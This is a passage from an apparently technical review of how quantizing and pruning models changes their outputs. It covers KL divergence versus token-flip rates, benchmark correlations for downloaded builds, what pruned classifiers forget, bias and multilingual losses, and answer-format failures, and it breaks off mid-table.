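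Felicio tested the relation on 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed versions of 19 models, using five collections of text. The nine kinds of change included quantization, pruning, layer removal and random noise. The original and altered models read the same words up to each position, so an early difference could not affect later comparisons. For a given model and text, all nine kinds followed nearly the same curve, within about 5.5%. The square-root relation held well up to a KL of about 0.25, which covers most 4-bit builds. Above that, it increasingly underestimated the number of flips. With simple rounding to 2 bits, nearly every token changed.

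### Comparing distances from different reports

Total variation grows in proportion to ε, as token flips do, so converting one to the other needs no square root. Felicio found a median of 1.05 token flips per unit of total variation, with 95% of the versions between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.02 therefore means about 2% of the top tokens have changed. KL can't be converted as simply, because κ varied fourfold between models and texts.

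The problem with KL comes mostly from averaging it before taking the square root. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.01 at every token, and another has a KL of 0.10 at one token in ten and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.01, but the square roots average 0.10 on the first text and 0.032 on the second, so the second should have only about a third as many token flips. Ordinary prose is more like the first text, while mathematics problems are more like the second because most of their tokens are nearly certain and only a few are uncertain.

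Felicio then took pairs of versions whose token flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often each measure gave the smaller distance to the version that changed more tokens.

| Where the two numbers come from | KL picks the wrong one | Total variation picks the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

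KL is therefore reliable for ranking builds within one report by the number of tokens they change, but less reliable for comparing figures from separate reports. For example, reported KL values of 0.01 to 0.03 for a popular 4-bit format usually come from short Wikipedia passages. *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, by localbench, reports higher values for the same format on real-world inputs of up to about 30,000 tokens.

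Felicio's rule for total variation passed a test on Python code in which the predictions were fixed in advance, and the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. In a second test, on three new models, the ratio fell to 0.91 on code for one of them. The rule isn't mathematically guaranteed. The proven limit allows several times more token flips than compressors cause, and the ratio is near 1 because most compressors disturb the scores roughly as random noise would.

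The rule can fail badly when that isn't so, as it did for Khan and Tiwari's model. Rounding the weights gave 0.92 flips per unit of total variation on familiar items, close to Felicio's figure, but 1.83 on the public benchmarks. Deleting layers gave only 0.07 on familiar items. Removing the top six layers made the model far less confident about nearly everything but kept its options in almost the same order, so the distance was large but only 0.9% of decisions changed. Khan and Tiwari restored most of the lost calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) by rescaling all the scores by a single number, which changes no decisions. In Felicio's language models, layer removal departed only slightly from the common curve, so the rule probably has to be checked for each type of model.

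Computers can also calculate KL wrongly, and the risk is greatest for the best builds, whose true KL is tiny. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) measured the error in PyTorch, the library most researchers use. In a comparison of two ways of running the same model, the library's standard function was off by more than 600% at two common precisions, while a calculation from the raw scores was off by less than 0.05%. Such errors can also make a build worse. In one test, eight layers were selected for protection from quantization using a low-precision KL calculation. Four of them were the wrong layers, which raised the resulting model's true KL by 9.8%.

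Some uses depend directly on the number of changed tokens. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them, keeping each token that matches its own top choice. The speed-up depends on how often the two agree. Felicio predicted that rate from total variation with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4% in working server software. Predictions from KL were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and by about 18% to 22% on code.

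For ordinary writing, a low token flip rate is weaker evidence than it seems that a compressed model will behave like the original. If 1% of tokens flipped independently, a 300-token answer would have only about a 5% chance of containing no flips. Flips tend to cluster, so the true chance is higher, and many flips only change the wording. But after a flip, the compressed model continues from a different text, and a measurement that gives both models the same text can't capture the effect on the rest of the answer.

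### Whether a smaller distance means a better build

Supporters of KL want it to indicate quality as well as changed tokens, and up to a point it does. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that added increasing noise to models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and finding facts in long texts. Accuracy held steady while KL stayed below 0.01, then fell roughly in a straight line. The paper uses that line to set a limit on KL. A developer measures accuracy at one level of damage, calculates the slope, and finds the KL at which accuracy would fall below a chosen target.

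Nikolić and colleagues tested the same idea on builds that people download. They collected 28 quantized builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. They ran each build on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, instruction following and tool use, and calculated the rank correlation between KL and average score. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower KL always went with a higher score.

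| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All builds | −0.72 (28 builds) | −0.86 (41 builds) |
| Builds far from the original | −0.80 (11 builds) | −0.94 (25 builds) |
| Builds close to the original | +0.00 (17 builds) | −0.24 (16 builds) |
| 95% interval for the close builds | −0.53 to +0.54 | −0.63 to +0.33 |

The strong overall correlations come mainly from badly damaged builds. Devstral's worst build, at under 2 bits per weight, has a KL of 3.52 and an average score of 0.089, while the good builds score about 0.70. KL gave no detectable help in choosing between the close builds, which is the choice people usually face. Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 versions of the measurement, including perplexity, longer passages and the share of matching top tokens, and none did better.

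This is good evidence that KL can't be relied on to rank good builds, but it doesn't show that KL is unrelated to their quality. The intervals are wide enough to include a moderate correlation in either direction. The team also set the boundary of the close group so that the correlation inside it would not be significant. When they used every build that kept at least 99% of the original's score, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23. This cutoff avoids the circularity, but selecting builds with nearly equal scores also tends to weaken any correlation with those scores.

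The close builds may differ too little to rank anyway. Two publishers, Unsloth and bartowski, each released a build of Devstral in the same 6-bit format, with the same size and the same KL of 0.0027, but their average scores were 0.711 and 0.697. That gap is two-thirds of the whole range for the 16 close builds of Devstral, which score between 0.690 and 0.711. Most of the variation among the close builds could well be chance, which no measure can predict. If so, the study agrees quite well with the noise experiments, in which accuracy stayed flat at low KL.

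All four authors also have a commercial interest, because they work at ByteShape, which publishes quantized models such as *North Mini Code 1.0 GGUF* and made ten of the 28 Qwen builds. One of these has the highest score, 0.731, despite a larger KL than 15 of the other 16 close builds, so ByteShape benefits if buyers stop ranking builds by KL. Without ByteShape's two builds in the close group, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.3 instead of zero. With 15 builds that still isn't significant, but it is similar to the figure for Devstral, whose close group contains no ByteShape builds. Unsloth, which recommends KL, has the opposite interest, since its build has the lowest KL in the Qwen collection.

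### How many answers change, and in which direction

Nikolić and colleagues explain their result by splitting a change in score into the number of flips and their direction. If *V* of a benchmark's *N* items flip and a share *f* of those flips are gains, there are *fV* gains and (1 − *f*)*V* losses, and the change in score is

$$\frac{fV - (1-f)V}{N} = \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N} .$$

Suppose 60 of 1,000 items flip, with 27 gains and 33 losses. Then *f* is 27/60, or 0.45, and the score changes by 60 × (0.90 − 1)/1,000 = −0.006, a fall of 0.6 percentage points. If the 60 flips were 15 gains and 45 losses, the score would fall by 3 percentage points.

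Among the close builds, KL correlated with the number of flips (+0.94 for Qwen and +0.55 for Devstral) but not significantly with the share of gains (−0.14 and −0.41). A few benchmarks were exceptions, such as MMLU, where Devstral builds with a higher KL had a clearly smaller share of gains. Among heavily damaged builds, the number of flips and the share of gains are linked, because a model that has changed a great deal has usually changed for the worse. KL can therefore be used to detect serious damage.

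Khan and Tiwari found the same split in a different kind of model. Their 4-bit rounding changed 171 of 800 decisions on the public benchmarks. The score fell by only half a point, because 52 changes turned a right answer wrong (losses), 48 turned a wrong answer right (gains), and 71 replaced one wrong answer with another. Deleting eight layers changed 194 decisions, with 57 gains and 53 losses, and the score rose by half a point. The uncompressed model answered only 37% of these questions correctly, not far above chance, so it had fewer right answers to lose than wrong ones that a random change could fix.

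Felicio gives a stronger example, comparing two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B. On GSM8K, both pruned models had a KL of 0.10 and nearly the same token flip rate. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8. This also limits how far a developer can trust a KL threshold derived from random noise, because two methods can change about the same number of tokens and do very different amounts of harm.

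Measuring KL on the exact questions that users ask doesn't solve the problem either. Nikolić and colleagues measured it separately for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The typical KL on problems that a build failed was only 8% to 22% higher than on those it passed. They then compared one ByteShape build with five others, using only the problems that exactly one build in each pair had solved. The build with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it in 42% to 49% of cases, slightly below chance. The ByteShape build had the higher KL overall, so choosing by lower KL probably tended to favour the other build. The result may therefore show mainly that the ByteShape build was good at programming.

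Keeping the sign of each change helps show whether compression made the model better or worse, which a distance score alone doesn't. llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, can report how much the probability of the word that came next in the text rose or fell at each position. If the rises and falls are about equal, the quantization has mostly added noise, but if the falls are clearly larger, the build has become worse at predicting the text. Like a test with an answer key, this measure treats the text as correct, so it can show damage to prediction but not whether the build's answers are good.

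A developer can reasonably use distance from the original model to reject badly damaged builds before running benchmarks, with a cutoff set for that model and that text. Felicio recommends counting token flips directly to find out how many decisions have changed, whenever both models can be run on the task, since this takes no more work than calculating a distance. Developers need to test builds on the task they will be used for to choose between two good ones or decide whether their changes do harm. A build can stay within a distance limit and still invent steps when it follows a written procedure, and its internal features can change even where its outputs remain close to the original's.

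## Which knowledge and which examples are lost

A compressed model that scores 1 point below its original may have lost 1 point on every kind of question, or 20 points on a single kind that makes up a twentieth of the test. The average is a fair summary only in the first case. Flip counts and distances averaged over a whole test have the same limitation, because they show how much the model changed but not on which kinds of question.

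### Images that change class under pruning

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) were the first to study in detail what compressed models lose, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 classes), ImageNet (1,000 classes) and CelebA (celebrity faces, sorted by whether the hair is blond). During training they pruned 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each network's weights, setting the smallest to zero. Two training runs of the same network give somewhat different answers even without pruning, so they trained 30 networks at each pruning level and compared the groups.

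An image is a pruning-identified exemplar, or PIE, if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differs from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones. For example, if 18 unpruned networks label a photograph "canoe" and 17 pruned ones label it "paddle", it is a PIE. The definition doesn't depend on which answer is right, so researchers can find PIEs in unlabelled images.

The team also tested whether pruning changed the gap between a network's accuracy on each class and its overall accuracy. The table shows the ImageNet results.

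| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected | PIEs among 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Pruning half the weights lowered overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, but accuracy on 170 classes shifted significantly relative to the average. Some of these classes gained, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain, so the losses were more concentrated.

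Some of these counts are close to what chance would produce. The team used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would look affected even if nothing had changed. The 68 classes at 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence, while the 372 and 637 are far beyond chance. The PIE counts also need adjusting for chance. Rounding from 32 bits to 16 should barely alter a network, yet it produced 2,019 PIEs, more than pruning 30% of the weights did. Most of those images probably changed class because the networks already disagreed about them and the majority happened to be different in another set of 30. If so, pruning accounts for roughly 3,000 of the 5,136 PIEs at the 90% level.

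Eighty-five volunteers examined 1,230 ImageNet images, without knowing which were PIEs, to help find out what the affected images had in common. About 44% of the PIEs required a choice between closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the other images. PIEs were also more likely to contain several objects (59% against 40%) and to have a wrong or inadequate official label (20% against 9%). Blur and similar defects were no more common in PIEs than in the other images.

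The unpruned network correctly classified only 40% of the PIEs found at 90% pruning, compared with 81% of the other images. Many of the changes therefore replaced one doubtful answer with another, so "forget" is too strong a word for them. The team's tests on distorted images are better evidence of real damage. Pruning 90% of the weights cut accuracy by about 5% of its original value on clean images and 8% on brightened ones, but by 40% on images with impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels). Testing only clean images would have missed most of that loss.

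### How the choice of measure decides who loses

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, a 2020 follow-up by Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, broke down the CelebA results by sex and age. With 95% of the weights pruned, the error rate rose from 5.3% to 6.6%. The researchers conclude that compression amplifies bias against groups with few training examples. Their main example is men wrongly labelled blond. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training photographs, compared with 14% for blond women. The false positive rate rose by 50% for men (from 0.93% to 1.39%) and by only 6% for women (from 4.12% to 4.39%).

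The pattern is less clear for the opposite error, failing to recognise someone as blond. The last row of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond people missed by the original | 62.7% | 19.1% |
| Blond people missed after pruning | 67.9% | 26.8% |
| Rise in misses, in points | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Rise in misses, relative to the original | 8% | 40% |
| Loss of correct identifications, relative to the original | 14% | 10% |

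In the same networks, accuracy fell by more percentage points for women, and their errors rose more in relative terms, but men lost a larger share of their correct answers. A given change in points produces a larger relative change when the errors or correct answers being counted were rare to begin with. On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen to be very hard, 90% pruning cut the network's accuracy by 60%, but this was a fall of only about half a point, from 0.89% to 0.36%.

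The result for age is more robust because every measure agrees. The overall error rate rose by 2.1 percentage points (a relative rise of 36%) for people not labelled young and by 1.1 points (21%) for those who were.

### Well-known and obscure facts

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compressed language models lose obscure facts first, as might be expected because these facts appear least often in training data. The study applied 11 quantization and pruning methods at several strengths to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which gave 105 combinations of model and setting. It used two collections of factual questions, PopQA and Head-to-Tail. PopQA has about 14,000 questions, which the researchers divided into equal thirds by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Head-to-Tail has 18,171 questions about films, books,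 academic research and general knowledge, also in three popularity groups.

The main measure is retention, a group's accuracy after compression divided by its accuracy before. Another measure, the loss rate, is the share of questions the original model answered correctly that the compressed model gets wrong.

| Number of settings, out of 105, in which | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|
| obscure facts had higher retention than well-known ones | 104 | 82 |
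| well-known facts had lower retention than the test as a whole | 92 | 49 |
| well-known facts had a higher loss rate than obscure ones | 93 | 48 |

Wu and colleagues state without qualification in their abstract that compression reduces retention of well-known facts more than of lesser-known ones, but they write in the introduction that there is no consistent pattern and that moderate compression preserves all three groups at similar rates. With 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ or OmniQuant on PopQA, every group's retention was within 5.3 points of the overall figure. When the team pruned two of every four weights, or four of every eight, retention was 23 to 40 points above the overall figure for obscure facts and 4 to 14 points below it for well-known ones. The abstract therefore describes pruning on PopQA well, but not mild quantization or results on Head-to-Tail.

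Retention is also inflated for groups that started with low accuracy, because it counts newly correct answers. Llama answered 26% of PopQA questions correctly and scored about 30 points higher on the well-known third than on the other two, which implies roughly 46% accuracy on well-known facts and 16% on obscure ones. If compression turned 2% of wrong answers right by luck, retention would rise by about 10 points for obscure facts and 2 points for well-known ones.

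The loss rate avoids this problem because it covers only answers that the original got right. On PopQA, obscure facts still have a lower loss rate than well-known ones, but on Head-to-Tail the two rates are about equal. Newly right answers therefore probably explain why obscure facts were better retained in roughly a third of the Head-to-Tail settings. Guessing may also explain some of the PopQA result. A model with no information about a minor public figure may answer "politician" and be right, and it may still do so after compression. In most usable builds, answers about well-known facts also remained the most accurate, so users still get the worst answers about obscure subjects.

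The total losses were larger than one would expect from the usual scores. Two 4-bit builds of Llama, one made with GPTQ and one with AQLM, had the same WikiText perplexity of 8.45, compared with 7.13 for the original. But the GPTQ build lost 22% of the PopQA answers that the original had got right, and the AQLM build lost 57%. AQLM lost more at 3 bits (73%) than at 2 bits (59%), so something besides precision probably affected the AQLM builds.

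### Confidence in newly wrong answers

A new error does less harm if the model's confidence in the answer is low. Wu and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in each answer. They used a fifth of the questions to rescale it, so that about 60% of answers with a confidence of 0.6 should be right. For Llama under 4-bit GPTQ, the median confidence in newly wrong PopQA answers was 0.50 for obscure facts and 0.60 for well-known ones.

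The abstract calls such models "substantially confident", but 0.5 on this scale means a 50% chance of being right, and even a perfectly calibrated model gives some wrong answers that score. The figures are still a concern because the original model answers only about a quarter of PopQA correctly, so these errors score well above a typical answer. Software that withheld only low-confidence answers would still show many of these errors. The higher confidence in errors about well-known facts appeared in only 55 of the 105 PopQA settings, so it is not a general pattern.

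Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell in 100 of those 105 settings. Some of the largest drops came from models that compression had made useless. With 2-bit GPTQ, Llama's accuracy fell to 1% and its median confidence in newly wrong answers fell to about 0.03. Such a model is well calibrated because its confidence and accuracy are both close to zero.

### Bias shifts that cancel out

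Wu and colleagues also used WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in 40 occupations. They compared the model's scores for a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical reading of each sentence, and calculated the percentage of sentences for which the stereotypical reading scored higher. A result of 50% means no overall preference. When they rounded Llama to 3 bits with OmniQuant, this percentage rose by about 6 points for sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 for those with female pronouns, so the overall percentage hardly changed. Removing 15% of the layers raised it by about 7 points for male pronouns and lowered it by about 9 for female pronouns. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) adds that an average bias score also misses individual items that become biased only after compression.

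However, the reported uncertainty is large. For another pruned build of Llama, the 95% interval for the change in the total is −9.1 to +4.2 points. Shifts of 4 or 6 points in only half the sentences may well be chance, although the 16-point gap after layer removal is less likely to be.

The largest changes are in single occupations. After SparseGPT pruning in the 2:4 pattern, Llama's score for female secretaries fell from 72% to 19%, while the total fell by only 2.2 points. At 19% the model prefers the anti-stereotypical reading, so pruning replaced one strong preference with its opposite. But these percentages would fit a group of just 32 sentences (23 falling to 6), and Wu and colleagues picked out this case because it was the largest change among many, so its size is probably exaggerated. They acknowledge that firm claims about subgroups need an analysis that accounts for this selection.

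### Why the studies disagree about rare cases

Hooker and colleagues found that compression harms unusual examples most, while Wu and colleagues found that it often leaves obscure facts intact. This is partly because the two teams looked for rare cases in different ways. Hooker's team used the PIE method, first finding the images whose answers changed after compression and then looking for what they had in common. This tends to pick out borderline images, which change class most easily. Wu's team sorted facts by popularity before compressing anything, and both of their measures start from the questions that the original model answered correctly. If the original answered few questions about obscure facts correctly, those few facts may have been firmly learned or easy to guess.

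The teams also used different baselines. In the work on faces, Hooker and colleagues report the relative rise in errors, while Wu and colleagues report the share of accuracy that remains. These measures can rank the same two groups in opposite orders, as the figures for blond men and women show.

The gap between groups also depends on how severe the compression is. Mild quantization leaves little difference to measure, and the most severe compression pushes every group's retention towards zero. With ShortGPT, which removes whole layers, the PopQA gap in retention between obscure and well-known facts was widest, at 42 to 53 points depending on the model, when 10% to 15% of the layers were removed. With 25% removed, it had narrowed to between 10 and 37 points. A study that tested only one compression strength could therefore have reported a large gap or a small one.

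Training may also contribute. The image classifiers kept training while they were being pruned, whereas Wu and colleagues did no training after pruning. When training minimises average error, repairing common cases helps more than repairing rare ones. The gradient and curvature argument of Tran and colleagues implies more harm to small groups, but a fact's popularity is not the same as the size of a group in the training data. Nobody has yet run both kinds of test on the same models, so developers should not assume that rare cases are either safe or at risk.

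### Losses by language

Most tests of compressed models are in English. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) compares the effects of compression across languages, using four models from Cohere. The table shows the average relative change for Cohere's two Command models at 4 bits, on tests of knowledge, translation and answering in the requested language. The Latin-script languages are German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, and the others are Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

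| Model and rounding | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 103 billion parameters, a scale for each small group of weights | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| 103 billion parameters, one scale per column | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| 35 billion parameters, a scale for each small group of weights | −0.4% | −1.5% |

Languages in other scripts lost more in every row, but the gap was only 0.3 points when the larger model was rounded carefully. On primary-school mathematics, the 35-billion-parameter model lost 2% in English and 13% in other languages, while the larger model lost slightly more in English (4.4%) than in other languages (3.0%).

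The script may not be the cause. Cohere has not published its training data, so the team used a public collection of web text as a guide and found that languages with less text tended to lose more. That collection has 26 gigabytes of Korean and 433 of Spanish, so the effect of script is hard to separate from the effect of having less data.

Native speakers also compared the 103-billion-parameter model's answers before and after 4-bit rounding, on 150 difficult prompts per language. They preferred the original's answers overall, but the difference between scripts disappeared, with an average drop of 10.6% for French and Spanish and 10.3% for Japanese and Korean. The paper's best-known claim is that a 1.7% drop for Japanese on automatic tests corresponds to a 16% drop in human ratings. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the 16% means that raters preferred the compressed model's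 answer 42% of the time instead of 50%, which measures how often it was worse but not by how much. With 150 prompts, the standard error is about 4 points, so 42% is only two standard errors below an even split. Korean fell by 12.0% at 8 bits but 4.6% at 4 bits, which is hard to explain except as noise. The average over languages is good evidence that people notice the damage, but the ratings are too noisy to show which language suffers most.

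Later work also found little or no language effect at 4 bits. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had an AI judge rate answers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on a seven-point scale, with 40 prompts each for English and Chinese prose. At 4 bits the Chinese ratings fell by 0.16 and 0.12 points, and neither drop was statistically significant. Both confidence intervals include losses greater than 0.3 points, Kaplan's equivalence margin, so the test did not show that Chinese was unharmed.

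At 3 bits, Qwen lost 0.9 points in Chinese and 0.5 in English, and Llama lost 2.0 in Chinese and 1.5 in English. Each model's gap between the languages is a little under two standard errors, so the evidence is moderate, but both models lost more in Chinese. Qwen did so even though a Chinese company developed it. English calibration text cannot be the cause, because Kaplan's 3-bit method uses no calibration data.

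Kaplan also reports that Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) found no significant multilingual effect when they quantized Llama-3.3-70B, and gives two reasons why this need not contradict Marchisio and colleagues. One is that larger models tolerate 4-bit quantization better, which fits the small losses of the 103-billion-parameter model. The other is that Borgersen and Goodwin used only automatic benchmarks, which Marchisio and colleagues had found insensitive. The second reason is less convincing, because the gap between scripts appeared in the automatic tests but not in the human ratings.

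Marchisio and colleagues focused on languages their models support. They expect larger losses in languages that barely appear in the training data, and those are also the languages with the fewest tests and human raters.

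## Whether passing a test means the model can do the task

Software can mark a multiple-choice exam in seconds, and perplexity needs no marking, so developers rely heavily on both. People usually want something else from a language model, such as a written answer, output another program can read, or a list of steps to carry out. Compression can damage any of these while exam scores and perplexity barely change.

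### Facts from memory and facts on the page

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *Compressing LLMs* that perplexity can miss damage from compression. They compressed Vicuna chat models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, mostly by pruning, and counted a build as matching its original if it kept at least 95% of the original's score. Perplexity hardly changed until pruning had removed 45% to 60% of the weights. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, the builds stopped matching once 30% to 35% of the weights were gone. On MMLU they stopped matching at a similar point, but their scores then fell more gradually.

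The pruned models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. With documents to consult, Vicuna-7B matched its original up to about 40% pruning and Vicuna-13B up to about 50%. Pruning also did little harm to their summaries of news articles, though it did more when the articles were long. In open conversation, where the model has to supply the facts itself, they matched the originals only up to about 25% pruning, and their answers became more repetitive. Good results in a search assistant, which reads documents before answering, are therefore weak evidence of how well the same model will answer from memory.

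Jaiswal and colleagues also report a loss of 8% to 10% on FreebaseQA from rounding to 8 bits. Later studies found much smaller losses on other tests, so this result may be due to the older models or the default settings. Because FreebaseQA and MMLU contain different questions, we can't tell from comparing them how much of the difference comes from the format.

### The same question with and without options

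Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, solved this problem by asking each question in two formats. In their main experiment, they used the Wanda method to prune half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then tested the model on 200 questions in each of nine languages from the TyDiQA dataset. Each question came with a passage of text. In the open format, the model wrote a short answer. In the multiple-choice format, software calculated the probability the model assigned to each of four options and took the most probable one as its answer.

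The team kept only the questions the original model answered correctly in both formats. It then counted how often the pruned model failed to write the answer but still picked it from the list.

| Model and questions | Share of these questions on which the pruned model only recognised the answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TyDiQA, English | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, TyDiQA, Russian | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, TyDiQA, Arabic | 35% |
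| Qwen3-8B, TyDiQA, Swahili | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, TyDiQA, Bengali | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, TyDiQA, all nine languages | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B, XQuAD (a second collection) | 32% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TyDiQA | 39% |
| Phi-3-mini, TyDiQA | 50% |

These are shares of all the questions the original model answered correctly in both formats, not just the ones the pruned model then got wrong. The pruned Qwen3-8B failed few questions in both formats, so it could still choose most of the correct answers it no longer wrote. Its accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% on written answers, but only from 90.0% to 86.8% on multiple choice.

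Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning mostly lowers the rank of correct answers without removing them from the model. When the pruned model could recognise an answer but not produce it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 among 151,936 possible tokens. The model always wrote its top-ranked token, so it answered wrongly even when the correct token ranked third or fourth. The team also randomly sampled ten answers to each question and counted a success if any of them was right. The original model scored 57.0% and the pruned model 56.3%. This is good evidence that the pruned model could still produce the answers, but it doesn't help a user who can't tell which of the ten is right.

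Scoring may explain part of the gap, because an answer counted as right only if it contained the reference answer's wording. In the paper's example, when asked what year the Azores were discovered, the original model answers "Around 1427" and the pruned model answers "the 15th century", which is true but counts as wrong. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the worked example may have helped by showing what style of answer the test required.

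The multiple-choice test was also unusually easy. Its wrong options were the answers to other questions, so the right option was probably often the only one that appeared in the passage. Accuracy fell only slightly when the team made the test harder with wrong options spelled more like the right answer, but these also came from other questions. An exam such as MMLU has no passage to match against, so the gap there could well be smaller.

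Smaller Qwen models were an exception. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8- and 14-billion versions clearly lost more accuracy when writing answers than when choosing them. In the smaller ones, multiple-choice accuracy fell as much or more, so a multiple-choice test would have revealed the damage. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Phi-3-mini is smaller than Qwen3-8B and had a larger gap. Every result comes from pruning half the weights, which is severe, and the study did not test quantization.

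Results from *ACE-Compression* on HumanEval's 164 programming problems suggest that the explanation depends on the type of pruning. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B solved a problem in one random attempt and how often at least one of 100 attempts worked.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | One attempt | Best of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.2% | 86.0% |
| Half the weights pruned, in any position | 49.3% | 76.2% |
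| Half the weights pruned, in a 2:4 pattern | 17.5% | 37.8% |

Giving the model more attempts recovered about half of the loss when pruning could remove any weights, but very little under the 2:4 pattern. The model pruned to that pattern could therefore practically no longer produce many working programs. Some other rows of the HumanEval results need checking. For example, the 4-bit and 8-bit GPTQ builds of the 70-billion-parameter Llama have identical figures in every column, which is unlikely by chance.

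### Right answers that software can't read

Quantization can also change the format of an answer without changing the answer itself. *ACE-Compression* scored answers to the 1,319 GSM8K problems in two ways. Strict scoring reads only the number after a set answer marker, while lenient scoring searches the whole response for the final number.

| Model | Version | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
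| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 76.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit GPTQ | 72.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Half pruned, any position | 70.4% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 82.1% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4-bit GPTQ | 83.2% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 84.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit GPTQ | 80.1% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Original | 94.7% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4-bit GPTQ | 94.4% | 90.1% |

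The two large models kept their lenient scores at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-7B lost 49 correct answers under lenient scoring but 219 under strict scoring, dropping from 442 to 223. A program that looks for the marker would receive about half as many usable answers from the compressed model, although its arithmetic had barely changed.

That case is somewhat artificial, because the original model put fewer than half of its right answers in the required format, and few developers would build a product on such a model. Llama-3.1-8B is a more realistic case. The original usually followed the format, and the 4-bit version lost 8.9 points under strict scoring and 4.4 under lenient scoring. About half of the loss that a user of the software would notice therefore came from the format of the answers.

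Strict scoring can also mislead in the other direction. Pruning half of Qwen2.5-7B's weights raised its strict score by 10 points but lowered its lenient score by almost 6. A developer who saw only the strict score would have thought that pruning improved the model's mathematics.

Developers whose software parses answers should therefore score the compressed model's output twice, strictly with their own parser and then leniently. If only the strict score drops, a clearer prompt or a more tolerant parser may be enough. If both drop, the model is solving fewer problems. Parsing failures can also leave a benchmark unable to produce a score. This happened on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, when pruning cut the number of readable responses from DeepSeek-V2-Lite by 36%.

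Tasks with several requirements magnify small losses in a similar way. IFEval gives a model instructions that software can check, such as a word limit, often several in one prompt. After 2:4 pruning, Qwen2.5-7B kept 74% of its score on individual instructions but only 63% of its score on whole prompts, which require it to satisfy every instruction. *ACE-Compression* interprets this as a loss of coordination, but independent failures on each instruction could also produce the gap. For example, if a prompt has two independent instructions and success on each falls from 79% to 59%, success on both falls from about 63% to 34%, or 55% of the original rate. Either way, a score for individual instructions will overstate how well the model handles complete requests.

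Asking for written answers helps only if the grading reliably separates good answers from bad ones. After 2:4 pruning, Llama-3.1-8B picked the true answer to a TruthfulQA question 28.5% of the time, down from 40.4%. Yet its written answers moved closer to the reference answers on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity, from −0.60 to −0.18. The paper sensibly does not treat this as an improvement in truthfulness. The next best option, a human or AI judge, costs more and adds its own noise.

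### Steps from the wrong procedure

Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, tested whether models could follow a written procedure, which is closer to what a business might want from them. They created 24 synthetic procedures, each with ten ordered steps and an eleventh that applies only under a certain condition. The prompt contained the procedure to follow and another as a distraction, and the model had to list the steps of the correct one in order. Each question came in two versions, depending on whether the system was in maintenance mode. With three random seeds, this gave 144 comparisons with the original model for each build of Mistral and Llama. The Qwen tests were smaller.

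Kennedy and Kennedy compared low-rank truncation with pruning the smallest weights, at roughly equal perplexity. They accepted compressed models with a perplexity of up to 1.15 times the original's. Their main measure was the number of invented steps, meaning steps the model listed that were not part of the procedure.

| Model | Compression | Perplexity, relative to the original | Change in invented steps per query (95% interval) |
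|---|---|---|---|
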